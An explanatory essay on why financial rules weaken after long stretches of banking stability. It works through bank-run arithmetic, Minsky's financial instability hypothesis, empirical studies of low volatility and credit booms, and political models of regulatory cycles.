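# Deregulation after long stretches of financial stability

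## What banking rules are for and how they weaken

Financial deregulation is a deliberate decision by a legislature or regulator to remove or relax a rule that binds banks or other financial firms. Governments have often written such rules after a systemic banking crisis, when failures or runs at many banks disrupt credit across the economy. They have often loosened them after a quiet period, a run of years without such a crisis. In *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle*, a speech he gave as a member of the board of the US Federal Reserve, Barr (2025) traced weakening rules through the Great Depression, the savings and loan failures of the 1980s and the crisis of 2008. He argued that weaker regulation tends to increase risk-taking in the boom and makes the bust more painful, but he also granted that some rules become obsolete and deserve repeal. Judging any particular loosening therefore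 requires knowing what the rule did.

### How a bank works, and how a run can kill it

A bank takes deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and lends the money out for years. Take a small bank with assets of $100 million:

| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | $90m | Deposits | $95m |
| Cash | $10m | Capital | $5m |

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets, funded by $95 million of deposits and $5 million of capital. Leverage is assets divided by capital, so this bank's leverage is 20 to 1, and a 5 percent fall in assets would wipe out the owners' stake. If borrowers default on $3 million of loans, the assets shrink to $97 million, the bank still owes its depositors $95 million, and the owners' stake drops to $2 million. Leverage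 also magnifies gains. A $1 million profit is a 20 percent return on $5 million of capital but only a 10 percent return on $10 million.

A bank can lose its capital even if its loans are good. Suppose every borrower will repay, but a rumour leads depositors to withdraw $30 million in a week. The bank pays the first $10 million from cash. To raise the other $20 million it has to sell loans quickly, and buyers who know little about the borrowers offer 80 cents on the dollar. The bank therefore sells $25 million of loans, and the $5 million loss wipes out its capital. It now has $65 million of loans against $65 million of deposits. Any further forced sale will leave it unable to repay the last depositors in full, which gives depositors a good reason to withdraw early.

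Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) illustrates this trap with a simplified version of a model that he and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. A hundred people deposit $1 each in a bank, which invests the money in projects that pay $2 per dollar after two periods, but only $1 if stopped after one. Everyone knows that 25 people will need their money early, but nobody knows at the start which 25. The bank offers $1.28 to those who withdraw after one period and about $1.81 to those who wait. If only the 25 withdraw, the bank liquidates $32 of projects to pay them, and the remaining $68 grows to $136, which is enough to pay the other 75 people about $1.81 each. Those 75 wait because they receive more than they would by withdrawing early.

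A run starts when depositors who could wait begin to doubt that the others will. Once a depositor expects more than 56.25 percent of the group to withdraw, it makes sense to withdraw too, because waiting would bring less than $1.28. If all 100 withdraw at once, the bank can pay only 78 of them in full. The bank's projects are equally sound whether or not there is a run. The outcome depends on what depositors expect of one another, and either expectation is self-fulfilling.

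Runs also spread from bank to bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which has insured US bank deposits since 1934, describes how this happened from late 1930. Banks that needed cash cut their lending and sold assets, which pushed down asset prices and left less cash in the community for other banks. Depositors also grew more sensitive to rumours as they watched banks close.

### What each tool does

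A capital requirement sets a minimum for the owners' stake. If the example bank had held $10 million of capital and $90 million of deposits, it would have had $5 million of capital left after the same fire sale. The drawback is that owners earn a lower return on each dollar they put in. Barr cites research that found that during the Depression, banks failed less often in states with stronger rules, including higher capital requirements. Those states may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the arithmetic.

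Deposit insurance prevents runs by changing what depositors expect. If the government promises to pay them whatever happens, they gain nothing by withdrawing before others, and in Diamond's model the run never starts. A private insurer could fail in a general run, whereas a government can raise taxes to honour its promise. Diamond also considers having the bank stop paying out after a set number of withdrawals, 25 in his example. This works if everyone knows how many people need cash, but when that number varies, some of those people can't withdraw their money.

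Deposit insurance does not prevent runs on funding it doesn't cover. Chicago Booth's *Bank runs aren't madness* quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying in 2009 that insurance had made runs by ordinary depositors largely obsolete, but that the events of late 2008 still resembled a classic panic, with the run coming from other providers of short-term funding.

Deposit insurance removes some of the penalties for bad management, as its opponents pointed out in 1933. Insured depositors have no reason to ask what the bank does with their money, or to leave or demand a higher rate if the answer is alarming, as uninsured depositors would. Suppose the example bank can make a bet that will either gain or lose $10 million. The owners would keep the full gain, but if the bet failed they would lose only their $5 million and the insurer would bear the rest. They may therefore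 favour bets that are bad for the bank and its insurer combined, and the depositors will not stop them. Diamond accepts that the guarantee can cause incentive problems where regulation is poorly structured. Athreya, in *Why Do Bank Runs Happen?*, writing as research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, warns that insuring more deposits increases banks' incentive to take risks and the burden on regulators. Because someone else has to do the monitoring that depositors have given up, relaxing the other rules while keeping the insurance is riskier than relaxing them in a system where depositors could still lose money.

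Limits on activities keep insured banks out of some lines of business. In 1933, for example, Congress separated commercial banking (deposits and loans) from investment banking (underwriting and dealing in securities). *The Glass-Steagall Act*, a Congressional Research Service analysis, notes that such a separation protects banks from losses on securities but also prevents them from using securities profits to offset losses on their loans.

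Regulation Q, the Federal Reserve's rule on deposit interest, capped what banks could pay savers, and the law behind it banned interest on demand deposits (ordinary checking balances). According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), supporters of the rule blamed the Depression in part on "excess competition", in which banks bid up deposit rates and then bought risky assets to cover the expense. Historians have since doubted that competition was the right target and point to other weaknesses, including state laws against branching that left most banks small and undiversified.

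Supervision is the continuing examination of individual firms by officials, as distinct from the written rules. An examiner can look at a bank's loans and judge whether they are worth what the bank claims. In late 1933 the FDIC had about three months to examine almost 8,000 state-chartered banks before it could insure them, and it turned down 12 percent of applicants.

### The settlement of 1933 to 1935 and the calm that followed

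Congress created most of these rules in about two years. By March 4, 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt took office, every state had declared a bank holiday, and some 4,000 banks never reopened. The Banking Act of 1933 created the FDIC, introduced the controls on deposit interest and separated commercial from investment banking. Securities laws passed in 1933 and 1934 required disclosure and set up the Securities and Exchange Commission to oversee the markets. The Banking Act of 1935 made deposit insurance permanent and widened the FDIC's supervisory powers. Bankers had fought the insurance hard, and the president of the American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous", but by April 1934 the association's executive council had endorsed it.

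The number of bank failures changed enormously. The figures up to 1933 come from the FDIC's history of the period, and those from 1934 on are totals from the FDIC's *Number and Deposits of BIF-Insured Banks Closed Because of Financial Difficulties*.

| Years | Bank failures | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–29 | 5,711 | 635 |
| 1930–33 | 9,096 | 2,274 |
| 1934–39 | 315 | 53 |
| 1940–49 | 100 | 10 |
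| 1950–59 | 31 | 3 |
| 1960–69 | 44 | 4 |
| 1970–79 | 76 | 8 |
| 1980–89 | 1,037 | 104 |
| 1990–94 | 466 | 93 |
| 1995–99 | 22 | 4 |

The two series do not match exactly. The earlier one covers all commercial banks that suspended operations, including some that later reopened. The later one covers only insured banks and leaves out savings and loan associations, which specialized in mortgages and had their own insurer. Both differences are far too small to explain the drop.

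It is hard to tell how much of the calm came from the rules. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, and the FDIC itself attributed much of this to other causes: the crisis had already weeded out weak banks, federal agencies had lent to the survivors, and the economy was recovering. Banks then bought large amounts of government debt during the war. The FDIC's *War and Recovery* puts cash and US government obligations at 79 percent of bank assets by the end of 1944. By then capital had fallen to 5.9 percent of assets, from 13.2 percent in 1934, so assets had risen from under 8 times capital to about 17 times. Examiners raised little objection because the assets were so safe. After the war, recessions were short and mild, and bankers who had lived through the Depression remained cautious lenders.

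It is also hard to credit any particular rule for the stability. The Congressional Research Service observes that the same act introduced deposit insurance and separated commercial from investment banking, so US history alone cannot show which of them stopped the runs, though insurance has the more direct connection. The ceilings on savings rates deserve very little credit, because they seldom constrained banks in their first three decades. In 1936 banks could pay up to 2½ percent on savings while Treasury bills yielded under ¼ percent, and as late as 1955 the ceiling was the same and bills yielded only 1¾ percent.

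Strict supervision suited most bankers at the time because the same rules shielded them from competition, but some politicians liked it less. In 1962 only one insured bank failed, at no cost to the FDIC. The next year Wright Patman, chairman of the House banking committee, said at the opening of the FDIC's new headquarters, "I think we should have more bank failures."

The annual number of bank failures stayed below 10 for 32 years after 1942. In the 1960s a new generation of bankers was pursuing faster growth, but a good economy hid the added risk until the recession of 1973 to 1975. Thirteen banks failed in 1975 and 42 in 1982. On one day in 1983 the FDIC handled six failures, more than in a typical year of the 1950s or 1960s. Hanc counts more than 1,600 insured banks that closed or needed FDIC assistance between 1980 and 1994 in *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s*, far more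 than in any other period since deposit insurance began.

The US quiet period therefore ended in the 1980s. The best-known act of deregulation, the 1999 repeal of the barriers between commercial and investment banks, followed the worst wave of bank failures since the Depression and then about five good years. People often describe the repeal instead as the product of a long calm in which memories of past crises faded.

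### How a rule weakens

Repeal is the most visible way for a rule to lose force, and probably the easiest to overrate. Barr uses "regulatory weakening" to mean both deliberate loosening and the failure of rules to keep up with a changing industry, and he thinks much of it is the second kind. The weakening of a rule that stays on the books can be called erosion, and it happens in several ways.

Officials can weaken a rule by reinterpreting its text. The 1933 act barred banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in securities business. The Federal Reserve at first read this as permitting affiliates that earned no more than 5 to 10 percent of their revenue from the restricted securities. In 1996 it raised the limit to 25 percent without a new act of Congress.

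Officials can also practice forbearance, which means choosing not to act against a firm that breaks a rule, usually in the hope that the firm will recover. In the 1980s the federal regulator of savings and loans loosened its capital requirements and enforced them less strictly. According to Barr, more than 500 of the savings and loans that still existed in 1989 were insolvent on their own books.

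A rule can also weaken without any official decision, when the market produces something the rule does not cover. The clearest example is Regulation Q, which capped the interest banks could pay on deposits. By 1966 Treasury bills paid nearly 5 percent, and the caps had begun to hold deposit rates below market rates. Banks gave depositors toasters and umbrellas in place of higher interest. In the 1970s savers turned to money market mutual funds, which invested in short-term debt, paid the market rate, let customers write checks and kept the value of a share at $1. The funds were close to bank accounts for savers, but they were not legally deposits, so the cap did not apply and they grew quickly at the banks' expense.

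Repeal came at the end of that process. Large depositors had always had better access to market rates, and by 1979 President Carter was calling the controls "unfair to the small saver". In 1980 Congress voted to phase out the interest ceilings on savings deposits by 1986, and in 1982 it sped up the phase-out. The ban on interest for demand deposits lasted until 2011. Few economists would want Regulation Q back, and Barr also describes the caps as outdated. But he criticizes Congress for lifting them without adequate safeguards against excessive risk, when banks and savings and loans suddenly had to pay more for deposits and sought riskier loans to cover the cost.

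## Minsky's argument that stability breeds instability

The American economist Hyman Minsky complained that standard economics left no room for financial crises. In the view he opposed, which *Minsky and Dynamic Macroprudential Regulation* (Kregel, 2014) summarizes, markets always correct themselves, so a crisis can only come from an outside shock or from crooked and incompetent bankers. Minsky argued that crises also grow out of success. When times are good, firms and banks borrow more and keep smaller reserves, until a disturbance that they could once have absorbed brings many of them down together. He called this the financial instability hypothesis and set it out in a 1977 article, the book *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* (1986), and the eight-page paper *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992).

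### Three kinds of borrower

Minsky sorted borrowers by comparing the cash they take in with the payments they have promised. A hedge borrower can pay both interest and principal out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but not the principal, and has to take out a new loan when the old one falls due. A Ponzi borrower can't cover the interest from income, and must borrow more or sell assets to pay it. The name comes from Charles Ponzi, who paid early investors with later investors' money, but a Ponzi borrower in Minsky's sense need not be a fraud.

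Take a company that owns an office building and collects $10 million a year in rent after costs. It pays 6 percent interest and has to repay a tenth of its debt each year.

| Debt | Interest | Principal due | Total due | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | $2.4m | $4m | $6.4m | Hedge |
| $60m | $3.6m | $6m | $9.6m | Hedge |
| $120m | $7.2m | $12m | $19.2m | Speculative |
| $180m | $10.8m | $18m | $28.8m | Ponzi |

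With $40 million of debt, the company has $3.6 million to spare each year. With $60 million, it has $0.4 million to spare, and losing one tenant could push it out of the hedge class. With $120 million, it can pay the interest but has only $2.8 million left toward the $12 million of principal due, and must borrow the rest. With $180 million, the rent doesn't cover the interest, so the debt grows even if the company buys nothing. A lender would lend this much only if it expected the rent or the price of the building to rise.

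The company can also change class without doing anything. Suppose it owes $120 million and the interest rate on that debt rises from 6 to 9 percent. Its interest bill goes from $7.2 million to $10.8 million, which is more than the rent, so it becomes a Ponzi borrower even though its building, tenants and debt are the same. If it owed $40 million instead, its payments at 9 percent would total $7.6 million and it would remain a hedge borrower.

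Higher rates also reduce the building's value. If buyers pay a price at which the annual rent yields the going interest rate, the building is worth about $167 million at 6 percent and $111 million at 9 percent. An owner with $120 million of debt therefore goes from having $47 million in equity to owing more than the building is worth.

Minsky expected this to happen on a large scale when a central bank tightened money to fight inflation. Speculative borrowers would become Ponzi borrowers, and existing Ponzi borrowers would quickly lose their net worth. Everyone short of cash would try to sell assets, and asset prices would probably collapse.

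Banks are speculative borrowers by design, because they continually replace short-term funding while their loans run for years. (In the 1992 paper Minsky calls banks hedge units in the middle of his passage on speculative ones, apparently by a slip.)

### Why good years change the mix

Minsky stated his argument as two theorems, though he offered no proof in the 1992 paper. The first is that an economy is stable under some financing regimes and unstable under others. If hedge borrowers dominate, the economy may well settle down after a disturbance. The more speculative and Ponzi borrowers there are, the more likely it is to amplify the disturbance. The second is that long prosperity moves an economy from stable financing regimes to unstable ones.

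The second theorem is surprising and needs an explanation. After several years of growth, few borrowers default, and a lender who insisted on large down payments can see that many of the customers he turned away would have repaid. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, point out that people can't observe risk directly, so they infer it from how much prices have moved recently.

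Many banks build the same inference into their risk limits. Suppose a bank allows its traders to lose no more than $10 million on a bad day. If securities have recently fallen 2 percent on a bad day, the traders can hold $500 million of them. If calm markets reduce that estimate to 1 percent, they can hold $1 billion under the same limit.

Safety margins also cost money. Minsky worked through the arithmetic in a 1972 paper that Kregel quotes. Banks at the time borrowed about $12 for every $1 of capital, so a bank that earned 1 percent on its assets earned about 13 percent on its capital. If it paid out a third of that as dividends, its capital grew by nearly 9 percent a year. To keep its return steady, the bank had to borrow another $12 for every dollar it retained, so its assets also had to grow by nearly 9 percent a year.

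A bank can earn a higher return on equity by raising its leverage. A competitor that stays at 13 to 1 then looks badly run, and in calm years it can't point to any losses that its caution prevented. Minsky added that managers who hold shares and stock options have a personal reason to want higher leverage, so he thought corporate banks were especially destabilizing.

New instruments help banks grow faster than the old limits allow. Minsky described bankers as "merchants of debt" who innovate in both the assets they buy and the liabilities they sell. By the 1970s banks were providing lines of credit and guarantees, which he called covert liabilities because they committed the bank to pay without appearing as ordinary borrowing.

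For a time the boom proves the optimists right. In the simplest version of Minsky's model, total profits equal total investment. When firms borrow to build factories, their spending becomes income for other firms, which can then repay their own loans. Lenders see those repayments and lend more. In the 1977 article, as excerpted in ERA's *Hyman Minsky on Financial Instability*, Minsky describes how this process reverses when a few visible failures make bankers reluctant to lend to anyone. Investment then falls, which lowers profits, so more borrowers struggle to pay. He wrote that "quite suddenly a panic can develop" unless government spending makes up the difference.

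### What Minsky said about regulation

Minsky thought that rules decay for the same reason that safety margins do. In a 1988 paper that Kregel quotes, he and Claudia Campbell argued that the search for profit drives firms to "avoid, evade and adapt to" regulation, so a rule stays effective only if officials reassess it often. The money market funds that drew savers away from banks under Regulation Q fit this description. Minsky wrote in 1994 that earlier reformers knew the institutions of their time and that their reforms worked for a while. As institutions changed, the inherited rules became "not quite right" and later "perverse".

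Minsky's argument is about erosion more than deregulation. Stability may also make voters and officials more willing to repeal rules, but that is a separate claim about politics.

Minsky and Campbell applied their argument to deposit insurance in a 1987 conference paper. Many people blamed deposit insurance's troubles in the 1980s on moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risk. Minsky asked why moral hazard had threatened the savings and loan insurance fund only after some 40 years of successful operation. He answered that banking had changed. In the 1960s a bank that needed cash sold liquid assets, but in the 1970s it was more likely to borrow. Safety margins had also shrunk, and borrowers and banks relied so heavily on incoming payments to make their own that a small shortfall could force them to sell assets with few buyers.

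They concluded that insurance works when banks fail one at a time through their own mistakes, because an insurer can estimate how often that will happen, but that it cannot contain a system-wide fall in asset values. They opposed several popular reforms, including risk-adjusted insurance premiums and capital requirements, because they thought these would make payouts more likely. They wanted Congress to admit that its liability was open-ended and to set up a well-funded institution to meet it.

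An open-ended guarantee is hard to reconcile with the rest of the hypothesis. In a fuller version of Minsky's model, profits equal investment plus the government deficit, so a deficit in a slump supports profits and lets borrowers pay debts they would otherwise have defaulted on. Minsky thought that such intervention had made a repeat of 1929–33 much less likely, but he warned that it could give the economy an inflationary bias. Intervention also rewards risky lending. If a bank recovers its money on Ponzi loans because the government stepped in, its managers have good reason to make more of them, since they avoided the losses that would have made them more careful.

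Minsky had proposed a different approach to bank supervision. He corresponded with the FDIC about examination procedures in 1966 and drew up a plan in 1967, apparently at the request of the Federal Reserve. Examiners at the time concentrated on each bank's condition and whether it obeyed the law. Minsky wanted them to project the cash a bank would receive and pay out under several assumptions about the economy. He argued that liquidity, the ability to raise cash when needed, depends on the institution and the conditions it faces and is not a fixed property of an asset. A bond that is normally easy to sell may be hard to sell when every bank needs cash.

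The examinations would also have traced banks' links with "fringe" institutions outside ordinary banking, so that new practices would not surprise officials. Kregel found no evidence in Minsky's papers that either agency followed up. In 2008 the FDIC still reported that comprehensive cash-flow analyses were rare at the banks it examined.

This work makes Kregel sceptical of fixed capital and leverage ratios. He accepts that they give banks more room to absorb losses, but he expects them also to give banks a strong incentive to find ways around the limits. That is a good argument for revisiting the ratios often, but a weaker one for abolishing them, since whatever capital a bank holds still protects its depositors.

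Minsky also proposed changes to the rules of the 1930s. In a 1995 paper on repealing the Glass-Steagall Act, he suggested letting one company own several subsidiaries, each with its own capital. One would take checking deposits and hold only government debt, so it would not need deposit insurance. Another would make short-term business loans with a partial government guarantee, and the riskiest business would rely more heavily on capital. Kregel worries that banks in such a system could no longer create new credit, which would leave investment dependent on government deficits or central bank lending.

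### Testing the hypothesis

Danielsson and colleagues looked for Minsky's pattern in stock prices from 60 countries, with the longest series running from 1800 to 2010. For each year, they measured volatility (how widely monthly returns varied) and compared it with a slow-moving trend estimated only from past data. They then tested whether unusually high or low volatility over the previous five years predicted the start of a banking crisis, controlling for national income, inflation, public debt, political institutions and recent crises.

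With the controls included, the level of volatility did not predict crises, but volatility below its trend did. For every percentage point by which volatility had averaged below its trend, the probability of a crisis rose by about 1 percentage point. That is a large increase, because a typical OECD country has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years, which is a chance of just under 3 percent a year.

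They also tested how often low volatility correctly identified the riskier of two years, when a crisis began in one and not in the other. Guessing would be right half the time, and low volatility was right 76 percent of the time. On a smaller sample from earlier research, it was right 80 percent of the time alone and 85 percent when combined with credit growth.

The study also found evidence of the intermediate steps in Minsky's story. Credit and leverage both tended to rise above trend after long spells of low volatility, based on credit data for 37 countries since the 1960s and leverage data for 31 countries since the 1980s. A 1 percent fall in volatility below its trend went with a 0.73 percent rise in excess credit and a 0.63 percent rise in excess leverage.

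The relationship does not appear in every period or sample. Danielsson and colleagues found no effect before 1914, when stock markets were small and most banks were partnerships, or in a sample of 24 OECD countries from 1967 to 2006, using either of two lists of crises. They attributed the second result to the small number of crises in that sample, and they did find an effect when they extended it back to 1800. They also found a strong effect between 1985 and 2006 in their full set of countries. Still, the 24-country sample covers much of the period in which rich countries deregulated their banks, so the lack of an effect there leaves a gap in the evidence.

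The study's implications for very long quiet periods are also unclear. The effect was strongest when volatility had been low for about five years and somewhat weaker over ten. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people eventually see low volatility as normal and stop adding risk. The method itself produces some of this weakening, because a long calm pulls down the volatility trend, so later calm years no longer count as unusual. The results therefore support the claim that a few calm years encourage risk-taking, but they don't show that risk keeps building for 30 years.

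The study contains little about regulation itself. In a 2016 draft, Danielsson and colleagues reported a stronger effect where financial markets were more prominent and less regulated, but they left this finding out of the published abstract.

In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, Baron and Xiong (2017) studied a later stage of the process. They measured how fast bank credit had grown relative to GDP over the previous three years in 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012, and how bank shares performed afterward. They defined a crash as a quarter in which bank shares fell by more than 30 percent, after subtracting short-term interest. The table gives the effect of a one standard deviation increase in credit growth, which is fairly large but not extreme.

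| Years ahead | Usual chance of a crash | Added chance after faster credit growth | Change in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | +2.7 points | −3.2 points |
| 2 | 13.9% | +3.3 points | −6.0 points |
| 3 | 19.3% | +5.4 points | −11.4 points |

The fall in returns is the more revealing result, because investors who knew that bank shares had become riskier would have paid less for them and earned more on average as compensation. After the largest credit booms, those above the 95th percentile of a country's past experience, bank shares lost an average of 37.3 percent in log terms, or about 31 percent in ordinary terms, relative to short-term interest over three years. A greater appetite for risk might explain why investors accepted low returns, but not why they held shares with a negative expected return. Baron and Xiong conclude that shareholders were too optimistic or neglected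 the risk of a crash. The results also hold for 1950 to 2003, which leaves out both the Depression and the crisis of 2008.

### Timing, learning and outside shocks

Minsky wrote of "prolonged prosperity" without saying how long that was. If a crisis can follow five good years or 35, no quiet period can refute him. The statistical studies make the hypothesis testable, but they do little to predict when a crisis will come. Credit growth explains only 2.8 percent of the variation in bank share returns one year ahead and 13.1 percent three years ahead. Baron and Xiong acknowledge that this makes it hard for policymakers to act at the right moment. Bank share prices don't help with timing either, because they tend to rise unusually fast before the peak of a credit boom. A regulator who follows Minsky has good reason to tighten rules during a boom, but may have to defend them for years before anything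 goes wrong.

Lenders have all heard of past crashes, and those who remember them should be able to profit from those who forget. Competition partly explains why lenders still don't learn. A bank that holds back in a boom gives up profits every year for a benefit that may arrive long after its managers have left. But that can't be the whole explanation, because shareholders lose their own money in a crash and investors could read banks' balance sheets throughout the period Baron and Xiong studied. They cite research on the American housing boom which found that people who worked in mortgage securitization bought second homes more aggressively than some comparison groups and did worse as a result. These people knew the market well and were buying for themselves, so bad incentives at work don't explain their mistake.

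Lenders may well learn from a crisis for a while. Danielsson and colleagues found that a country was less likely to have a crisis if it had had one in the past five years, and suggest that people become more cautious afterwards. Another possible reason is that a country still in one crisis can hardly start another.

It is also hard to say how much calm came before a given crisis, because some apparently quiet periods may have included serious banking trouble. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2019), in *Salient Crises, Quiet Crises*, used bank share prices from 46 countries between 1870 and 2016 to find episodes of distress that earlier histories had missed. They found that large falls in bank shares went with substantial contractions in credit and weak output even without a panic.

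Finally, some crises stem largely from events outside finance. Danielsson and colleagues link many banking crises of the 19th century to commodity prices, which mattered more when economies were largely agricultural. Minsky claimed only that his model could produce a crisis without outside shocks, so he could accept that shocks often start one. The damage a shock does can depend on how much debt people already have. In the office building example, the same rise in interest rates ruins the owner with $120 million of debt and barely affects the owner with $40 million. But low debt does not protect everyone. In Diamond's model, a run can destroy a bank whose investments are sound, even without a boom beforehand.

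## Why rules lose support while nothing goes wrong

A lender whose borrowers keep repaying learns something about them, even if he then trusts them too much. A legislator learns less from the same good years, because a low number of bank failures after Congress imposes a rule has two possible explanations. Banking may be safer than Congress thought, which is a reason to repeal the rule, or the rule may be working, which is a reason to keep it.

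### What calm years show about a danger

Suppose a danger initially seems as likely to be real as illusory. If it is real, the chance of a crisis is 5 percent a year without the rule and 1 percent with it. If it is illusory, there is never a crisis. The rule is in force for 30 years, and no crisis occurs.

A careful observer asks how likely those 30 calm years were under each view, with the rule in place. If the danger is real, the chance is 0.99^30, or 0.74. If the danger is illusory, the chance is 1. The observer therefore puts the probability that the danger is real at 0.74 / (0.74 + 1), or 43 percent, only slightly below the initial 50 percent.

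A forgetful observer does the same calculation but leaves out the rule. With a risk of 5 percent a year, the chance of 30 calm years is 0.95^30, or 0.21, and the observer's estimate of the probability of danger falls to 18 percent. Even someone who knows the rule exists leaves it out when they cite the low number of bank failures as evidence that banks are safe.

Suppose a crisis costs 20 percent of a year's GDP and the rule costs 0.2 percent of GDP every year. If the danger is real, the rule cuts the annual chance of a crisis by 4 percentage points, which saves 0.8 percent of GDP a year on average. The rule is worth its cost as long as the probability that the danger is real is above 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percent.

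| Calm years under the rule | Careful observer's belief in the danger | Forgetful observer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 47% | 37% |
| 22 | 44% | 24% |
| 30 | 43% | 18% |
| 50 | 38% | 7% |
| 110 | 25% | under 1% |

The forgetful observer repeals the rule after about 22 years without a crisis, and the careful one after about 110. If the danger is real, there is an 80 percent chance of no crisis in the first 22 years under the rule, so the forgetful observer will usually repeal a rule that works. Crises will then come about once in 20 years instead of once in 100. The careful observer can also repeal a rule that works, because even when the danger is real, there is a one in three chance of no crisis in 110 years under the rule.

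The careful observer learns even less from calm when the rule works better. If the rule removed the risk completely, calm would be expected under both views, and this observer's belief would stay at 50 percent however long the calm lasted. The forgetful observer would still repeal the rule after 22 years.

Calm can also be weak evidence in favour of a rule. In The Week's *Financial regulators are getting dangerously comfortable*, Jeff Spross complained that officials were treating economic calm as a reason to roll back the rules adopted after 2008, when it should have vindicated them. But in the example, calm never raises the careful observer's belief in the danger, and it supports the rule only if people also doubt that the rule works. Suppose three views are equally likely: the danger is real and the rule reduces it as before, the danger is real and the rule does nothing, or there is no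 danger. After 30 calm years, the probability of the first view rises from 33 to 38 percent, mainly because a real danger with a useless rule would probably have caused a crisis by then.

The example leaves out several things. Governments usually write bank rules after a crisis, so sceptics are more likely to say that conditions have changed and the danger has passed than that it never existed. The example also holds the danger constant, whereas in Minsky's theory it grows during calm periods as banks run down their safety margins. The observers in the example only count crises, but real observers can also look at banks' leverage, near failures and other countries, so they don't have to wait a century to learn about the danger.

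The costs are uncertain as well. Blinder (2014), in *Financial Entropy and the Optimality of Over-Regulation*, cites an estimate from the Bank for International Settlements for Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 crisis. Using nearly 100 economic models, the bank's experts found that the higher capital requirements would lower GDP by at most 0.22 percent after almost nine years, and that GDP would then start to recover. Blinder also thought the American recession could cost more than 50 percent of a year's GDP. If the rule in the example cost 0.22 percent of GDP every year and a crisis cost 50 percent, the rule would be worth keeping as long as the probability of danger was above 11 percent. The forgetful observer would then wait about 41 years to repeal it and the careful one about 208. These estimates don't cover how much the rules reduce the chance of a crisis,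 which matters just as much.

### Models of the regulatory cycle

In the example, one person weighs the costs and benefits and decides, but in a model the economist Joshua Aizenman built in 2009, voters decide. Lee (2011) lists the model's main assumptions in *Comment on "Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Underregulation and Overregulation"*: regulation costs money, people face individual risks and revise their estimates of the chance of a crisis, and a majority vote sets how much to spend on regulation. As calm continues, people expect fewer crises and want to pay less to prevent them, so regulation falls below the level best for society. After a crisis, it rises above that level.

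Aizenman describes a paradox: "the better the regulator's performance, the lower the demand for its services". He adds that nobody can name the people a regulator saved from a crisis that didn't happen, while the firms that bear the cost of the rules know who they are. Prevented crises therefore get too little attention in politics, and would even if voters reasoned as well as a careful observer.

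Lee doubts that majority rule is the main cause of weak regulation. He also asks who could act as the model's all-knowing regulator, who sets the best level of regulation. He thinks the model does not fully account for how hard it is for regulators to keep up with financial innovation and globalization. If he is right, rules can become too weak even when voters still want strong ones.

Elections can make swings in regulation larger than the changes in public opinion behind them. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) models a politician who cares about both the economy and being re-elected. For example, a bank with $10 of capital and $90 of deposits can buy a safe asset or a risky one that makes a profit in normal times and a loss in a recession. Outside banking, only competent politicians know whether that loss would be 20 or 50 percent. The rule limits how much of the bank's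 money can go into the risky asset. Bankers want no limit, because they can lose only their capital. The best limit for society is the highest one at which the bank's capital could cover the loss, which is $50 if the risky asset would lose 20 percent and $20 if it would lose 50 percent.

Voters can't observe competence directly, so they judge it by the rule a politician chooses. Suppose that after years of stability they are optimistic and expect a recession to cause a loss of 20 percent rather than 50 percent. An uninformed politician will set the limit at $50. A competent politician who knows that the loss would be 20 percent would also prefer $50, but then voters could not tell the two apart, so she sets a looser limit, say $60. The uninformed politician doesn't copy her, because he fears that the loss might be 50 percent and he cares somewhat about the damage. Voters therefore take the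 looser limit as a sign of competence. If a recession comes, the bank loses $12 but has only $10 of capital, so her attempt to look competent has caused a banking crisis. After a crash, when voters are pessimistic and the risk really is high, the same incentive leads her to make the rule too strict.

In the model, informed politicians sometimes go against the public mood. If voters are very optimistic but a competent politician knows that the loss would be 50 percent, she can set the right limit of $20 and still look competent, because an uninformed politician would think such a strict rule too costly to copy. The worst outcome comes from the uninformed politician, who acts on what the public believes, sets a limit of $50 and exposes the bank to a $25 loss. Almasi and colleagues take that belief as given, so their model explains why politics amplifies a change in mood but not why the mood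 changed.

They also argue that political polarization makes the problem worse. When voters care mostly about competence, looking competent wins so many votes that an uninformed politician would copy any rule a competent one chose, so the competent one can't stand out. Polarization reduces the number of votes at stake enough for her choice to signal competence. But according to their formula, once the signal works, further polarization reduces the overshoot, because looking competent wins fewer votes.

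Gerding's *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation* (2013) makes a broader argument without a mathematical model. Drawing on three centuries of financial crises, he proposes a "regulatory instability hypothesis", a name adapted from Minsky. He assumes that an asset price bubble changes the incentives of officials and firms. He concludes that regulation fails just as the risk of a crisis rises, and that its failure then feeds the bubble.

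Gerding describes five ways financial rules weaken during a boom. Policymakers come under pressure to help the market, so they repeal rules, enforce them less, grant exemptions or decline to apply them to new products. Firms break more rules because they profit immediately, while any penalty comes later. They also work harder to find legal ways around the rules. Some rules are procyclical and loosen automatically in a boom, such as a limit on trading losses that is based on recent price swings. Others, including some capital requirements and government guarantees, encourage investors to crowd into the same assets. Gerding thinks these effects are most dangerous when they weaken rules on leverage and credit, because the extra borrowing pushes up prices and hides mistakes about risk.

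Gerding's hypothesis is about bubbles, so it gives little reason to expect rules to weaken in a country that goes decades without a bubble or a banking crisis. It also has no timetable for when rules weaken, which makes it hard to test against Aizenman's model, in which calm alone is enough to weaken them.

Blinder, an economist at Princeton, proposes a financial entropy "theorem" (the quotation marks are his). He argues that, except during and after crises and scandals, rules tend to weaken over time because firms find ways around them and press for changes to regulations and laws. His "proof" rests on nine premises, including that finance attracts clever people, that getting around a rule pays well and that major laws are hard to pass.

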